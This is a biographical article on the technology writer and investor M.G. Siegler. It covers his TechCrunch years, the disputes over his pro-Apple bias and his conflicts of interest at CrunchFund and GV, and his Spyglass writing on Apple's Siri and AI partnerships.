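# M.G. Siegler: technology blogger, venture investor and writer of Spyglass

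## From web developer to TechCrunch writer, up to 2011

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a blog, column and newsletter with his opinions on Apple, Google, the AI companies and the rest of the technology industry. He started it in 2024, after about four years as a reporter on start-ups and large technology companies and then about thirteen as a venture investor, buying stakes in young companies for a fund.

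### Film scripts, websites and a blog

Siegler grew up outside Cleveland, Ohio, and studied film at the University of Michigan, though he nearly chose engineering. After graduating in 2004, he moved to Los Angeles. He described the jobs that followed in Startup Grind's *From The Vault MG Siegler (TechCrunch)*, an interview before an audience of entrepreneurs in the summer of 2011. He worked as a production assistant on a straight-to-DVD film, as an assistant to a producer on the Warner Bros. lot, and then as an intern and script reader at Ben Stiller's production company. A script reader reads the scripts that come in and writes "coverage", which Siegler compared to a book report. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the scripts were awful (*Juno* was one of the exceptions). He rose to be the last reader before Stiller's own people, which was useful training for a reporter who would later receive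 many start-up pitches.

He left film when he moved to San Diego. He did some freelance script work there, took web development classes and got a job at a local firm building the front end of websites, the part visitors see. He had blogged as a hobby since about 2004. Now that he worked with technology all day, he began writing about it, often to complain. A few of his posts appeared on Techmeme, a site that gathers the technology stories people are discussing. A writer at VentureBeat, a news site covering start-ups and their investors, noticed his name and asked him to contribute, which led to a full-time job.

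Siegler is usually said to have joined VentureBeat next, in 2007, and TechCrunch in 2009. His statements in a February 2011 interview, The Brooks Review's *MG Siegler’s iPad Life*, support both dates. He said he had been at TechCrunch for about two years and at VentureBeat for a year and a half before that, which means he started at VentureBeat in the second half of 2007 and at TechCrunch in early 2009. He had lived in San Francisco for three years by the time of the interview, so he probably wrote for VentureBeat from San Diego at first. In *The Crunch*, a much later Spyglass post, Siegler remembers being at TechCrunch through a heyday in "the 2008/2009 timeframe", but the interview is better evidence because it is closer to the events.

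Michael Arrington, who ran TechCrunch, had seen how much Siegler was writing for VentureBeat. The two had the same conversation about a job roughly four times, months apart, before anything came of it.

Siegler kept up his personal blog alongside his day job. In Uses This' *MG Siegler*, an interview from his TechCrunch years, he said the blog was called ParisLemon and was for his own thoughts. He also had a second site for film reviews written in haiku. Some years later, in HuffPost's *MG Siegler Spills the Beans*, he said he had probably written most of his best pieces after midnight, when people stopped calling and messaging him.

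### How TechCrunch worked

Arrington, a former lawyer, had founded TechCrunch in 2005 to profile new internet companies. Its approach was to publish quickly and stay close to the people it covered. Nieman Lab's encyclopedia of news organisations describes a feverish posting pace and large barbecues for the Silicon Valley crowd.

Senior writers had a lot of freedom. Siegler told the Startup Grind audience that he had no supervision and wanted none, and that he might publish a post at five in the morning or two in the afternoon. He published nearly every day and had only started taking a day off at weekends in the past year. His reason was that if something interesting was happening, he wanted to be writing about it rather than reading about it.

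This temperament did not suit embargoes, under which a company briefs several outlets in advance and they all agree to hold the story until a set hour. Arrington announced in 2008 that TechCrunch would stop honouring them, but by May 2011 the site had no real policy, Siegler told Fuld in *An Interview with MG Siegler of TechCrunch*. He said he would accept an embargo now and then if he was certain it would hold, but that they almost never did, and that he disliked letting the public relations industry decide when he could write. TechCrunch went further in pursuit of a story in 2009, when it published confidential Twitter documents that a hacker had stolen. This set off an argument about whether any outlet should have used them.

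The venture investor Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *Whither TechCrunch?* that TechCrunch got scoops because people in technology chose to leak to the site whose audience they wanted to reach. He also credited Arrington with the site's voice and swagger. Such leaks may well be accurate, but they usually suit the person leaking, and a reporter who depends on them has some reason to stay on good terms with the source.

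Getting a new company into TechCrunch worked in much the same way. Siegler said that the writers could not keep up with the number of pitches and relied on "social filters", or introductions from people they already knew. Founders without such a contact could use a tips inbox, which he admitted the staff did not go through well enough. Fortune's *The end of TechCrunch* (2011) compared the site to a Buddha that entrepreneurs visited to pay their respects in the hope of a reward, and argued that the start-up scene would be better off without TechCrunch.

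Stories about big companies brought TechCrunch most of its traffic, but its standing came from covering start-ups. Siegler had covered Apple at VentureBeat and continued to do so at TechCrunch. In *The Crunch* he quotes Crichton, a later TechCrunch writer, who said that an article on a start-up drew a fraction of the readership of one on Apple, because nobody searches for a company they have never heard of. But founders and chief executives read the start-up articles, and advertisers would pay to reach them. Siegler agrees, and credits Arrington with insisting that start-ups stay at the centre even as the big companies came to dominate the traffic. The Apple coverage that made Siegler's name was therefore among the work that drew large numbers of readers. His opinions about Apple could still be sincere, but strong ones were never going to hurt the site.

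Arrington had invested in companies that TechCrunch covered. According to InformationWeek's *TechCrunch Disrupt*, he openly rejected the idea that reporters should have no stake in what they cover, and while he owned the site he had no boss who could object.

That changed when AOL, the old internet access company, bought TechCrunch in September 2010. Silicon Florist (2010), a Portland start-up blog, put the rumoured price at about $25 million on the day of the news. *Michael Arrington's Road to Millions*, by the rival blogger Om Malik on Om.co, treated the sale as a turning point for the whole trade, because bloggers who had been outsiders five years earlier were now the media. Siegler defended the deal to Fuld, saying that TechCrunch had never raised outside money and had little to spend, and that AOL brought resources and had left the writers alone. He told a Startup Grind audience in AOL's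 building that he had no idea what his AOL title, programming director, meant. But by September 2011, AOL and Arrington were fighting over Arrington's new venture fund, and Siegler wrote a post headlined "TechCrunch As We Know It May Be Over".

### What he wrote, and how it held up

Siegler's best-known argument about Google in these years was that it had given away control of Android, and that carriers in the United States were using that control against their customers. Google gives Android, its phone operating system, to handset makers and mobile carriers, who may alter it. In a TechCrunch poll, readers had said they chose Android phones for their "openness". Siegler responded on 9 September 2010 with a piece whose headline began *Android Is As Open As The Clenched Fist* and went on to express a wish to punch the carriers. OSnews' hostile reply, *Android Not Open*, lists his examples.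 Sprint's EVO 4G and Verizon's Droid 2 came loaded with unwanted apps, some of which the owner could not remove. Verizon was rumoured to be planning its own app store, and had made a deal with Skype that kept Skype off other carriers' Android phones.

OSnews objected that Android's openness lay in the choice it gave buyers. They could pick among many Android phones on many networks, while the iPhone then meant one device and AT&T. It added that carriers in the Netherlands meddled far less. Several readers pointed out in the comments that Siegler had limited his claim to the American market in his opening sentence. Not all free-software enthusiasts defended Android. FOSS Force's *Can Android be More Open?* largely agreed with Siegler, though it noted that Android was still more open than most embedded Linux systems. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, later gave the company's answer, which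 OSnews' *Rubin* summarises as saying that open means open for carriers too.

In his reply, Rubin more or less concedes the facts. He and Siegler disagreed about whose freedom the word "open" should describe, and Siegler's case was reasonable for an ordinary American buyer but weaker for anybody else. In January 2012, Technologizer's *Which is It, Google?* (2012) still sided with Siegler and blamed Google for giving in to the carriers. The criticism did Android little harm in the market, where its share kept growing.

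Siegler's biggest scoop of the period came on 2 September 2011, when he reported having used a tablet that Amazon had not yet announced. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon tablet*, he said the device had a 7-inch colour touchscreen, which probably recognised two fingers instead of ten, and no e-ink. It would cost $250 and could be released as early as November. Amazon had dropped a plan to launch a 10-inch model at the same time and would release it in early 2012 if the smaller one sold. Engadget's *TechCrunch reveals the Amazon Kindle Tablet* (2011) highlighted his belief that the device ran on a single-core chip. Daring Fireball's *MG Siegler’s Hands-On Report on the Imminent Amazon Kindle Tablet* (2011), published on a blog that mostly covers Apple, predicted that the tablet would be the first successful rival to the iPad.

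Amazon unveiled the Kindle Fire on 28 September and began shipping it in November. Siegler had correctly reported the screen, the software and the month. He was wrong about details he could not see by holding the prototype: the price was $199, the chip had two cores, and no 10-inch version appeared early the next year. This is a good record for a report based on handling a prototype.

Siegler repeatedly argued that Apple should be judged by profit and company value rather than market share. When Fuld asked him in May 2011 whether Apple was in trouble because Android was gaining share faster, Siegler called the comparison bogus, since it set one phone against dozens and soon hundreds of others. That summer he covered Apple minute by minute as it passed the oil company Exxon to become the most valuable company in the world. He told the Startup Grind audience that the great uncertainty was Steve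 Jobs, but that Tim Cook ran the operation superbly and Apple was "set for a long time". Jobs resigned within weeks. By the time of *The Crunch*, Apple was worth $3 trillion and Exxon about $400 billion, roughly what Siegler remembered both companies being worth in 2011.

His predictions about products and other firms were less reliable. He expected Apple to make a television set, but it did not do so in that decade. He thought HP, which had bought the phone maker Palm, might be more interesting than the Nokia and Microsoft alliance for a couple of years, but HP abandoned its Palm-derived phones and tablets three months later.

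The Startup Grind interviewer also asked Siegler for odds on several products. He gave Google+, then a new social network, a 30 percent chance of rivalling Facebook. He had been watching how many readers it sent to TechCrunch, and had just annoyed Google with a story saying that the early rush was fading. Google shut the consumer version in 2019. He gave 80 percent to Milk, a new company from the well-connected founder Kevin Rose, because of several projects that he said it was not talking about yet. Milk released one app and closed it in early 2012, when Google hired Rose. Two forecasts are a tiny sample, but Siegler did better on the product he had judged from traffic figures than on the one where he seems to have had inside knowledge. The difference is relevant to his later writing because his access was about to get much better.

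### The charge of pro-Apple bias

By 2011 Siegler was often called an "Apple fanboy". *The Macalope Weekly*, a humorous column about Apple's critics, noted that the label had been applied to him twice in a single week and responded to two of the accusers, the technology writers Dan Lyons and Ed Bott, who had called him a "canonical Apple fanboy". When OSnews relayed his Amazon scoop, it apologized for the source ("Okay, it's from Siegler") and expressed some relief that the story contained no Google-bashing. The reputation lasted after he left the job. Business Insider India's *What The World's Biggest Apple Fanboy Has To Say* (2013) still introduced him by his "unabashed pro-Apple bias".

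Siegler admitted to liking Apple, and a TechCrunch post of June 2010 is titled *You're Damn Right I'm A Fanboy*, but he disputed the suggestion that he liked it blindly. *The Apple Blogs Vs. Brooke Crothers* (2011) quotes his fullest answer, from December 2011, in which he said he was a fan of Apple's work because the work was great. He had not owned an Apple product until about six years earlier, he wrote, and in the 1990s, when he was going to midnight launches of Microsoft products, he more or less hated Apple's. He credited his change of mind to hard work and attention to detail under Jobs rather than to marketing.

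This is partly right. Siegler had switched sides once, which at least showed that he could, and his enthusiasm had limits. In the Brooks Review interview he said he hated Apple's official iPad case, found the screen close to unusable outdoors and would keep his laptop over the iPad if he had to choose. He also preferred Microsoft's phone software to Android because Microsoft was trying something different, while Android felt like a poor copy of the iPhone. Nelson harshly criticized TechCrunch's ethics on his weblog, Some Bits, but singled Siegler out for well-researched and accurate stories.

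But any fan would say "I like it because it is good", and Siegler himself had given a less flattering account of how fans think. Asked at Startup Grind why Google+ users got so angry at criticism, he said that people come to identify with a platform, so an attack on it feels like an attack on a small part of themselves. He said he was as guilty of this as anyone, citing his devotion to FriendFeed, an early social network. He did not extend the point to Apple, but it seems to apply there too, since he counted himself a member of the Apple fan community in the same conversation. Years later, in *Nearly Afar*, he wrote that he had never much minded being described as pro-Apple because the description "felt roughly accurate", and that the company's rise had warranted most of the praise.

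Critics in these years accused Siegler of letting his tastes bias his writing, which any reader could see and allow for. They directed their complaints about money at Arrington, who left AOL in September 2011 to run the new fund, CrunchFund (Associated Press, 2011). Three weeks later, Siegler agreed to join him there as an investor, according to *Q&A with MG Siegler* (Primack, 2011).

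## Venture investing at CrunchFund and GV, 2011 to 2024

### CrunchFund and the break with AOL

Arrington set up CrunchFund with Patrick Gallagher of VantagePoint Venture Partners, and the news came out on 1 September 2011. They had about $20 million from limited partners, outside investors who leave the choice of companies to the fund's general partners. The largest was AOL, which also owned TechCrunch and employed Arrington to run it, so the fund's main investor owned a publication that could make its companies better known. AOL's chief executive, Tim Armstrong, confirmed a share of about $10 million, according to Xconomy's *TechCrunch and CrunchFund*. Primack (2013), in *CrunchFund's future*, put it at $8 million and added that the fund quietly raised another $7 million later.

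Much of the rest came from firms that competed with CrunchFund for the same start-ups. *CrunchFund*, a page by Austin Ventures, one of these backers, lists Accel, Greylock, Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint and Sequoia, as well as the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and every general partner at Benchmark. The day after the launch, Primack (2011) wrote in *CrunchFund confusion* that the backers wanted access to Arrington's network rather than a return, since a few hundred thousand dollars meant nothing to them. In 2013 Primack wrote more bluntly that the venture firms hoped to secure coverage in TechCrunch for their own companies, or at least to avoid bad coverage.

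AOL did not let reporters at its other sites invest in companies they covered, but Armstrong made an exception for Arrington, saying that TechCrunch had "different standards" and was open about it. In March 2009 Arrington had promised to sell his technology investments because rivals were using them to attack the site's credibility, but in April 2011 he announced that he was investing again. One of his new investments was in Milk, Kevin Rose's company, so Siegler's boss held shares in Milk when Siegler gave it an 80 percent chance that summer.

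Kara Swisher of the rival site AllThingsD called the arrangement "hopelessly corrupt" because it could give TechCrunch extra leverage over start-ups that needed coverage, Xconomy reported. AOL then changed its account of Arrington's job several times in about a day. It variously said that he would keep a smaller role at TechCrunch, report to AOL's venture arm, or leave the company and blog unpaid. In its final account, he was an employee of the venture arm and could not use TechCrunch to find deals, although Primack pointed out that AOL had earlier approved a plan to do exactly that. Arrington replied that his employment was not the real issue and demanded that AOL give TechCrunch full editorial independence or sell it back to its original shareholders. AOL did neither, but removed him and kept its stake in the fund.

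Siegler published "TechCrunch As We Know It May Be Over" on 6 September 2011. *TechCrunch writer fears the site is doomed* (Roush, 2011) quotes it at length. Siegler conceded that TechCrunch could probably survive without Arrington, since it had plenty of readers and made good money, but he thought it would lose something that readers rarely saw but would miss. He thought bringing in an editor from AOL would be a colossal mistake, and he hoped, perhaps naively, that readers could change the company's mind.

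Siegler also argued in the post that AOL was eliminating conflicts of interest so large that a writer would have to disclose them anyway. "The conflicts we need to worry about are the ones not disclosed", he wrote, because they are more common and more subtle, and they deceive readers. He believed nobody could fix those, so AOL was making a show of fixing the large ones.

He was probably right that hidden conflicts of interest do more damage, but that is a poor reason to allow a visible one. A month later, it became clear that he was speaking partly from experience.

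### Joining the fund

Siegler announced on 3 October 2011 that he was joining CrunchFund, a month after its launch. Descriptions of his role vary. VentureBeat later called him a "surprising partner recruit", while peHUB's *Google Ventures Hires MG Siegler Away from Arrington’s CrunchFund* said he launched the fund with Arrington and Gallagher. Siegler thanked the two for the chance "to start CrunchFund alongside them", and GV's *M.G. Siegler*, his profile on the firm's website, calls him a "founding partner". He told Primack that he was an equal general partner with the other two. "Founding partner" is a reasonable title for someone who joined a month into a fund that might run for ten years. But investors had promised nearly all of the $20 million before he signed up, so he was not a founder in the sense of having raised the money.

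In the same email interview, Siegler said he would have become a venture investor with or without CrunchFund. Several firms had approached him, and he had told them all that he was unlikely to move before the fall. His main reason was that he had become close friends with many founders and knew things about their companies that he could not publish without betraying a friend. "You can argue about whether or not that should be disclosed", he said, but the information itself bothered him more. Those founders knew other good founders, and he thought he would have been a very good investor over the previous few years.

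These friendships and the talks with venture firms are good examples of the subtle conflicts he had described in September. As an investor he could act on what he knew, and the conflicts would have ended if he had stopped writing. But he kept writing a TechCrunch column, so the friendships were still a conflict, and he now also had money in some of the companies.

The only risk to his judgement that Siegler mentioned to Primack was that, as a reporter used to spotting "hot" companies, which make good stories, he might mistake them for "good" ones, which make good businesses. He said he was not too worried about this. In *The future of venture capital*, a second piece published that day, Primack (2011) suggested that young founders wanted investors who resembled them, and that connections now counted for more than experience in finance. Some readers replied that hiring a blogger was a sign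 of a bubble. Primack thought both explanations could be true.

### The Path affair

CrunchFund was an investor in Path, a San Francisco social network. In February 2012 Path was caught copying the address books from users' iPhones without permission, and Nick Bilton, a technology writer at the New York Times, wrote about it. Arrington published an attack on Bilton, calling him a pit bull, and Siegler then published his own. They argued in part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Silicon Valley tech bloggers truly objective?*, that Path had only done what was normal in social networking.

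They had a point about the facts, because the newspaper's own reporting had found Twitter and other companies collecting personal information in a similar way. But a widespread practice hidden from users is a bigger story than one company's lapse. A company in trouble would also want a friendly columnist to argue that everybody does it.

Dan Lyons, the Newsweek columnist who had already mocked Siegler as an Apple fanboy, then criticised both men in a post. SiliconANGLE's *MediaWatch* (2012) reproduces much of it. Lyons described a formula in which a blogger builds an audience and then asks venture firms for perhaps $500,000 each to start a fund. He said the firms pay because the sum is trivial to them and they don't want to annoy an influential writer. In his account, they also expect the blogger to praise their companies and attack any reporter who criticises one. Lyons said this had just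 happened to Bilton. He called Siegler "a nasty little ankle-biter" who had previously attacked him and Josh Topolsky of The Verge.

Siegler and Arrington answered Lyons in much the same tone. MIT Technology Review's *Understanding the Controversy Over Silicon Valley’s ‘Journalism’* (2012) faulted the two for dwelling on Lyons's supposed jealousy of their success instead of addressing the charge of bias. Arrington did at least try to address it, pointing out that he often criticised companies he had invested in and had always spoken his mind.

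### Whether disclosure is enough

Lyons was partly right about the venture firms, since Primack gives a very similar account of why they backed CrunchFund. But the plan does not seem to have worked. Primack expected many of the rival firms to stay out of a second fund because they had got so little TechCrunch coverage for their money. Arrington's record does not fit that of a hired publicist either. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had publicised an Airbnb customer's complaint about a trashed home and criticised the company's response while he was trying to invest in it. He expected to lose the deal, but Airbnb let him invest anyway.

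MIT Technology Review made a milder criticism that is harder to answer. It argued that journalists don't invest in companies they cover because they could easily talk themselves into opinions that would make them money. They would still feel sincere, so speaking their minds would not protect against this bias. The magazine also credited the bloggers with helping to end the pretence that reporters have no preferences, and said their openness about their tastes had revived analysis and even the essay online.

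Siegler was quarrelling with other journalists before he had a fund, as Lyons's own complaint shows, and he may well have written the same thing about Bilton without a stake in Path. But readers could no longer tell whether money had influenced him. They only had to allow for his tastes when he defended Apple at TechCrunch, whereas his tastes and his investment both favoured Path.

Arrington's answer to the conflicts of interest was to disclose them, and AOL eventually adopted this approach. In October 2012, after Arianna Huffington had lost responsibility for TechCrunch, the site brought Arrington back as a writer and expanded Siegler's contributions. "Are they conflicted? Yeah, of course they are", wrote Jay Kirsch, the AOL executive in charge, as Beaujon (2012) reported for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. Kirsch promised that TechCrunch would always be open about the conflicts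 and said its readers were smart enough to put the columns in context. Swisher had rejected this argument when Armstrong made it a year earlier, calling transparency "a complete canard" that would cover up more wrongdoing than it revealed.

Swisher's prediction is hard to check, but disclosure has practical limits. The Los Angeles Times noted that sites usually disclose a stake in the company they are writing about, but not stakes in its competitors or the writer's hopes of investing in a company later. Kevin Rose had put money into CrunchFund and, according to Michael Carney of the technology site PandoDaily, was also an early investor in Path. A complete disclosure from Siegler about Path would have had to mention both CrunchFund's stake and that of Rose, whose money he was managing.

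Kirsch's position works fairly well for a column, because readers can follow the argument and discount it if they know what the writer has invested in. It works less well for news, where readers depend on the writer for the facts, and it doesn't help when a writer decides not to write a critical piece.

### Siegler's record at CrunchFund

CrunchFund invested erratically at first, sometimes putting $10,000 into a new start-up and sometimes buying a small piece of a company already worth a billion dollars or more. It later settled on stakes of $100,000 to $500,000 in young companies. By May 2013, Primack reported, it had spent just over half its capital on more than 80 companies. Ten of them had been sold or had otherwise returned money, and the partners had written off one. The fund's annual rate of return was between 20 and 30 percent, a good figure, but the fund was only 20 months old and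 still held most of its companies, so much of the gain must have been on paper.

peHUB counted 94 companies on a list that Siegler kept on his personal site, among them Uber, Airbnb, Pinterest and Square. These were the fund's investments, and three partners shared them. Primack wrote of a "perception" that Siegler was the most active of the three in finding new deals, without naming anyone who held it. Carney credited him with leading the fund's early investments in Vine, Mailbox, IFTTT and Tilt. Both accounts suggest that the network Siegler had built as a reporter was useful to him as an investor, as he had told Primack it would be. But they rest on what people in the trade were saying, and the buyers of small stakes in Uber or Airbnb had little to do with how those companies turned out.

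### Google Ventures and London

On 6 May 2013 Siegler announced that he was leaving CrunchFund to become a general partner at Google Ventures, Google's investment arm. John Gruber (2013) of Daring Fireball wrote that he "did not see this one coming". Siegler's partners at CrunchFund were apparently surprised too. According to Primack, he had been talking to Google Ventures for months but told them only the week before.

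Siegler said he joined Google Ventures because he had enjoyed investing and wanted to go deeper. In the announcement, quoted by VatorNews, he wrote that the firm could invest in a company at any stage and had people with experience of starting companies and building products. He would work with Wesley Chan and Kevin Rose on seed and early-stage investments, the first money a start-up raises. Rose had moved to Google after Milk closed. Siegler told VentureBeat that he and Arrington remained on great terms. His role model was Michael Moritz of Sequoia, another reporter who had become an investor. When asked about the quip that anyone could be a venture capitalist now, he said that anyone could be a deep-sea diver too, but that didn't make it a good idea.

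Siegler's move to Google Ventures changed his conflict of interest more than it reduced it. CrunchFund had 61 limited partners, while Google Ventures had only Google, which by 2014 was allotting it about $300 million a year. Siegler had spent much of 2010 and 2011 arguing that Google had sold out Android's users to the carriers. He was now an Apple enthusiast investing money for one of Apple's largest competitors, which he joked about at the time. Google Ventures insisted that it invested for profit and not to further Google's strategy. This addressed a worry that founders had, but it did little to resolve the conflict for readers of his column, which he intended to continue.

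In July 2014 Google Ventures opened a London office with a $100 million fund for European start-ups, and Siegler went there to help. The Next Web's *Google Ventures announces 100 million investment fund European startups* described him as a temporary "liaison" to the four partners there. Lega Nerd's *Google Ventures arriva in Europa con un fondo da 100 milioni* reproduces a tweet in which Siegler clarified that he would remain a general partner in the American fund.

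Carney was suspicious. Siegler had been in the Bay Area office for 14 months and had made ten investments. Rose was moving to a part-time role in the same few weeks, and Chan had left in January. Carney heard that the London job involved hiring and setting up the office, but no investing. Some people in the industry told him that both moves were voluntary, others that they had been ordered from above. He suggested that Google Ventures might be quietly clearing out partners who had disappointed it, and argued that in either case the start-ups they had backed no longer had a partner looking after them.

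Later events count against the clear-out theory in Siegler's case. He spent about a year in London, according to TWiT's *M.G. Siegler*, a biography on the podcast network's site, then returned to the San Francisco office and remained a partner for years. Carney's complaint about the start-ups is more persuasive, because founders take seed money partly to get the attention of one particular partner. Carney's article also bears on Lyons's theory. As Carney disclosed, CrunchFund had invested in PandoDaily while Siegler was a CrunchFund partner, but the article was still critical of him.

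### Investments and the Slack board

GV's profile of Siegler lists seven companies he backed: the podcasting service Anchor, which Spotify bought; CTRL-Labs, which made a wristband for controlling computers and was bought by Meta; the reading app Matter; Slack; the payments company Stripe; the newsletter publisher theSkimm; and Universe, an app for building websites. At least three deal in reading, publishing or audio, which may reflect his earlier work as a writer. The profile gives no amounts or dates, and other people at GV would have worked on these deals too. Siegler credited journalism with teaching him to look for founders who communicate well, since they have to persuade users, employees and later investors.

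Slack, the workplace messaging company, is the best known of his investments that came with a reported board role. According to Wikipedia, Siegler joined its board of directors in 2014, and VatorNews' *Workplace collaboration company Slack raises 120M* (2014) reported that he and John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins would become directors. Their firms had just led a $120 million investment that valued Slack at $1.12 billion. But Fortune's *Term Sheet Friday October 31* (2014), whose writer had spoken to Doerr the night before, reported that Doerr would be a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote.

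A better source is Index Ventures' *Slack Raises $160M at $2.8B Valuation*, which announced another funding round six months later. It lists the full board of directors as Slack's chief executive, Stewart Butterfield, and three investors from other firms, then mentions Doerr and Siegler in a separate sentence. Siegler was therefore not a director in April 2015 and was most likely an observer, as Doerr was. The Ninth Circuit's *Pirani v. Slack* also does not name him among the individuals a shareholder sued over Slack's 2019 stock market listing, though this is weaker evidence because boards change.

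### Writing on the side, and leaving GV

Siegler wrote a column for TechCrunch throughout the 19 months before he joined Google Ventures, although he wrote on joining that he had "laid down the proverbial writer's pen" at the start of that period. The column seems to have ended in 2014, the date on his career listing at NFX, but his TWiT biography from after his return to San Francisco still mentions it.

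After that he wrote mainly on his own sites. For more than a decade he published sporadically on 500ish, a Medium site for posts of about 500 words, though he admits he often missed that limit. He sent his first newsletter in August 2016. 5ish was a newsletter of about five links with comments. Before it, he ran a newsletter on a service called Revue, which he then moved to Substack, where he published 5ish for a few years. Reletter's directory entry, *5ish*, lists 101 issues. If that covers all seven years, he sent one every three or four weeks, whereas he had posted daily at TechCrunch.

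The date Siegler left GV is not certain. The Wikipedia article *M. G. Siegler* has him at the firm until 2024, citing his LinkedIn page for a June departure. But Spyglass had started early that year, and its first post, *In From the Cold*, already described him as "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes" after a dozen years in venture capital. A likely explanation is that he had already moved to a lesser role at GV. The Network Search's career listing, *M.g. Siegler*, has him as a general partner until 2023 and then as a venture partner, usually a looser, part-time position, until 2024.

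He therefore probably left GV in two steps, giving up his main job in 2023 and his remaining tie to the firm around the middle of 2024. The evidence for the second step is thin because it comes from career listings. If the dates are right, he wrote the first few months of Spyglass, including any posts about Google, while he still had a position at the venture arm of Google's parent company. The career change looks voluntary. Siegler wrote that he had been thinking about such a site for years and had always wanted to run it from somewhere far from the Bay Area, and he had moved his family to London by the time it opened.

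## Spyglass since 2024: form, business and coverage of Apple

### Why he started it

Spyglass probably opened on 22 January 2024. Siegler's *One Year Undercover* marked the publication's first anniversary on the day he published a column about Stargate, a data-centre project. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate late in the evening of 21 January 2025, London time.

In the first post, Siegler complained that much of what he had read about technology during his years as an investor was uninformed, and that people who should have known better repeated it as fact. He thought he could do better, partly because of what he had learned and partly because he had left the Bay Area. After 15 years there, he felt he was losing the perspective on the industry that growing up in Ohio had given him. He nearly called the site From Afar.

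Siegler planned Spyglass as a cross between Gruber's Daring Fireball, which publishes short posts that link to something elsewhere and comment on it, and Ben Thompson's Stratechery, which emails longer analysis to subscribers. He also took some inspiration from Money Stuff, a Bloomberg newsletter in which Matt Levine uses his experience as a Goldman Sachs banker to explain finance. Siegler hoped his dozen years in venture capital would help him in the same way.

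In a footnote he softened his complaint about bad coverage and attributed much of it to incentives. People who know exactly what is going on have little reason to tell anyone, and often good reason not to. Those who want to publish tend to know less, or have a biased account from a source whose motives they have missed. This fairly describes the leaks that TechCrunch relied on, and it is a reason to read a former insider. But Siegler added that there were still things he could not talk about. He may know that a story is wrong without being able to say why, so readers have to take his word for it.

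He described himself as "a writer who invests", which implies he had not given up investing, and the site's about page still introduces him as a long-time technology investor. No disclosure of his holdings, or of any interest left over from GV, has turned up.

### How the publication works

Siegler explained the plan the next day in *3 Great Products*, a title borrowed from the way Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone. The blog would be mostly free and would send readers elsewhere. The column would carry his own analysis, and he would soon charge for it. The newsletter would be free, with links and comments.

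He wanted no advertising. He wrote that subscribers would really be paying for his time, and that knowing they had paid would make him work harder and keep him honest. Subscriptions free him from advertisers and from an owner like AOL, though a writer who depends on them still has some reason to tell subscribers what they like to hear.

Spyglass still charges $10 a month or $100 a year for the "Inner Ring", which includes all the columns and commentary, audio versions of the columns and a full feed for news-reading apps. Non-paying readers get the newsletter and the free posts. Because there are so many posts, members have to opt in to receive every one by email.

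Siegler published 665 posts in the first year, nearly two a day. He said he had aimed to write himself back into shape. His newsletter, the Dispatch, began as a weekly roundup and went daily in the summer of 2024. Readers liked it, but he suspended it in January 2025 because it left too little time for longer writing and he was tired of following the political news after the change of administration in Washington. For the second year he planned to write one substantial piece each weekday, which paying members would receive daily and free readers once a week.

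The break was short, and Spyglass' *Inklings*, the newsletter archive, lists frequent issues again by May 2025, many of the later ones under the name Signal. The newsletter called Inklings began on 22 April 2026 and reached its thirtieth issue in mid-October. Siegler's *Inklings #029* (2026) is typical. It opens with a few paragraphs on Apple's crowded autumn and then comments on linked stories, at one point mocking Google for announcing yet another product called Gemini. A companion newsletter, Afterthoughts, is shorter and more conversational.

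He is also a regular podcast guest. Big Technology Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Personal Superintelligence, Layoffs and Payoffs, Writing With AI* introduces him as the guest for its discussion on the first Monday of each month, and he returned to the show in October 2026 to talk about AI assistants. He appeared on the 400th episode of Gruber's podcast, The Talk Show, in May 2024.

### Siri, from ChatGPT to Gemini

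Siegler has written more about Apple's troubles with AI than about almost anything else. His index of the subject on Spyglass, *Apple's AI Saga*, lists well over a hundred posts from between January 2024 and February 2026. Many are about Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, which Apple launched in 2011 and then let fall behind.

Siegler mainly proposed that Apple let another company's AI answer questions put to Siri. In *Jolting Siri Back to Life* (2024), he wrote that ChatGPT looked like the fastest way to fix Siri and that Apple should risk some of its prestige to use it. He also saw why Apple might refuse, since a spoken assistant would somehow have to make clear that an answer came from OpenAI. Three days later Apple presented Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, with a cautious version of the idea in which Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT after asking the user's permission.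 Apple also promised a Siri that could draw on the user's own messages and plans, but then failed to deliver it.

By January 2025, Siegler was losing patience with Siri. In *Should Apple Switch Off Siri?*, Siegler (2025) pointed out that AI could now pass PhD-level exams while Siri could not correctly name the winner of the Super Bowl. After Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported in early March that a properly conversational Siri might not reach customers until 2027, Siegler recommended the change outright in *Apple Should Swap Out Siri with ChatGPT*. Under his proposal, the old Siri would keep simple tasks such as setting timers and turning off lights, while anything resembling a search would go to ChatGPT by default, after a single warning during phone setup. Apple might have to pay OpenAI billions of dollars, but it could replace ChatGPT with its own models once they were good enough, as it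 had done with other partners' technology. The developer Manton Reece (2025) wrote that Apple wouldn't do it, but that the idea was legitimate because two years was a long time to gamble with something so important.

Within four months Apple was considering it. Bloomberg reported on 30 June that the company had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models for testing on Apple's servers, and that Anthropic's Claude had done best. In *Hey Siri, Time for that Lobotomy* (2025), Siegler said this was "as predicted". But he saw a problem with the price. Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, rising steeply, and the most Apple had ever paid for a company was $3 billion, for the headphone maker Beats. He thought this might make OpenAI the leading candidate again.

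Google won instead. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a version of Google's Gemini model. Siegler explained in *Apple Finally Agrees to Fix Siri* that this price was easier to accept because Google already paid Apple more than $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine, so the two could subtract one sum from the other. Bloomberg expected Apple to keep quiet about its supplier, but Siegler thought Apple might well say more, and advised it to "suck it up and own it". The companies announced the deal in a joint statement on 12 January 2026, as Liedtke reported in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google,’* (2026).

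Siegler was right early about what Apple needed and kept to his argument when it sounded extreme, but he was wrong about the supplier. In March 2025 he mentioned Google as an alternative but preferred ChatGPT because it led the market and he saw no sign that Gemini was catching up. "As predicted" is also generous, because in his January and March columns he argued for what Apple should do without firmly predicting that it would. The idea was not his alone either, since the press had reported in the spring of 2024 that Apple was talking to Google and testing ChatGPT inside Siri.

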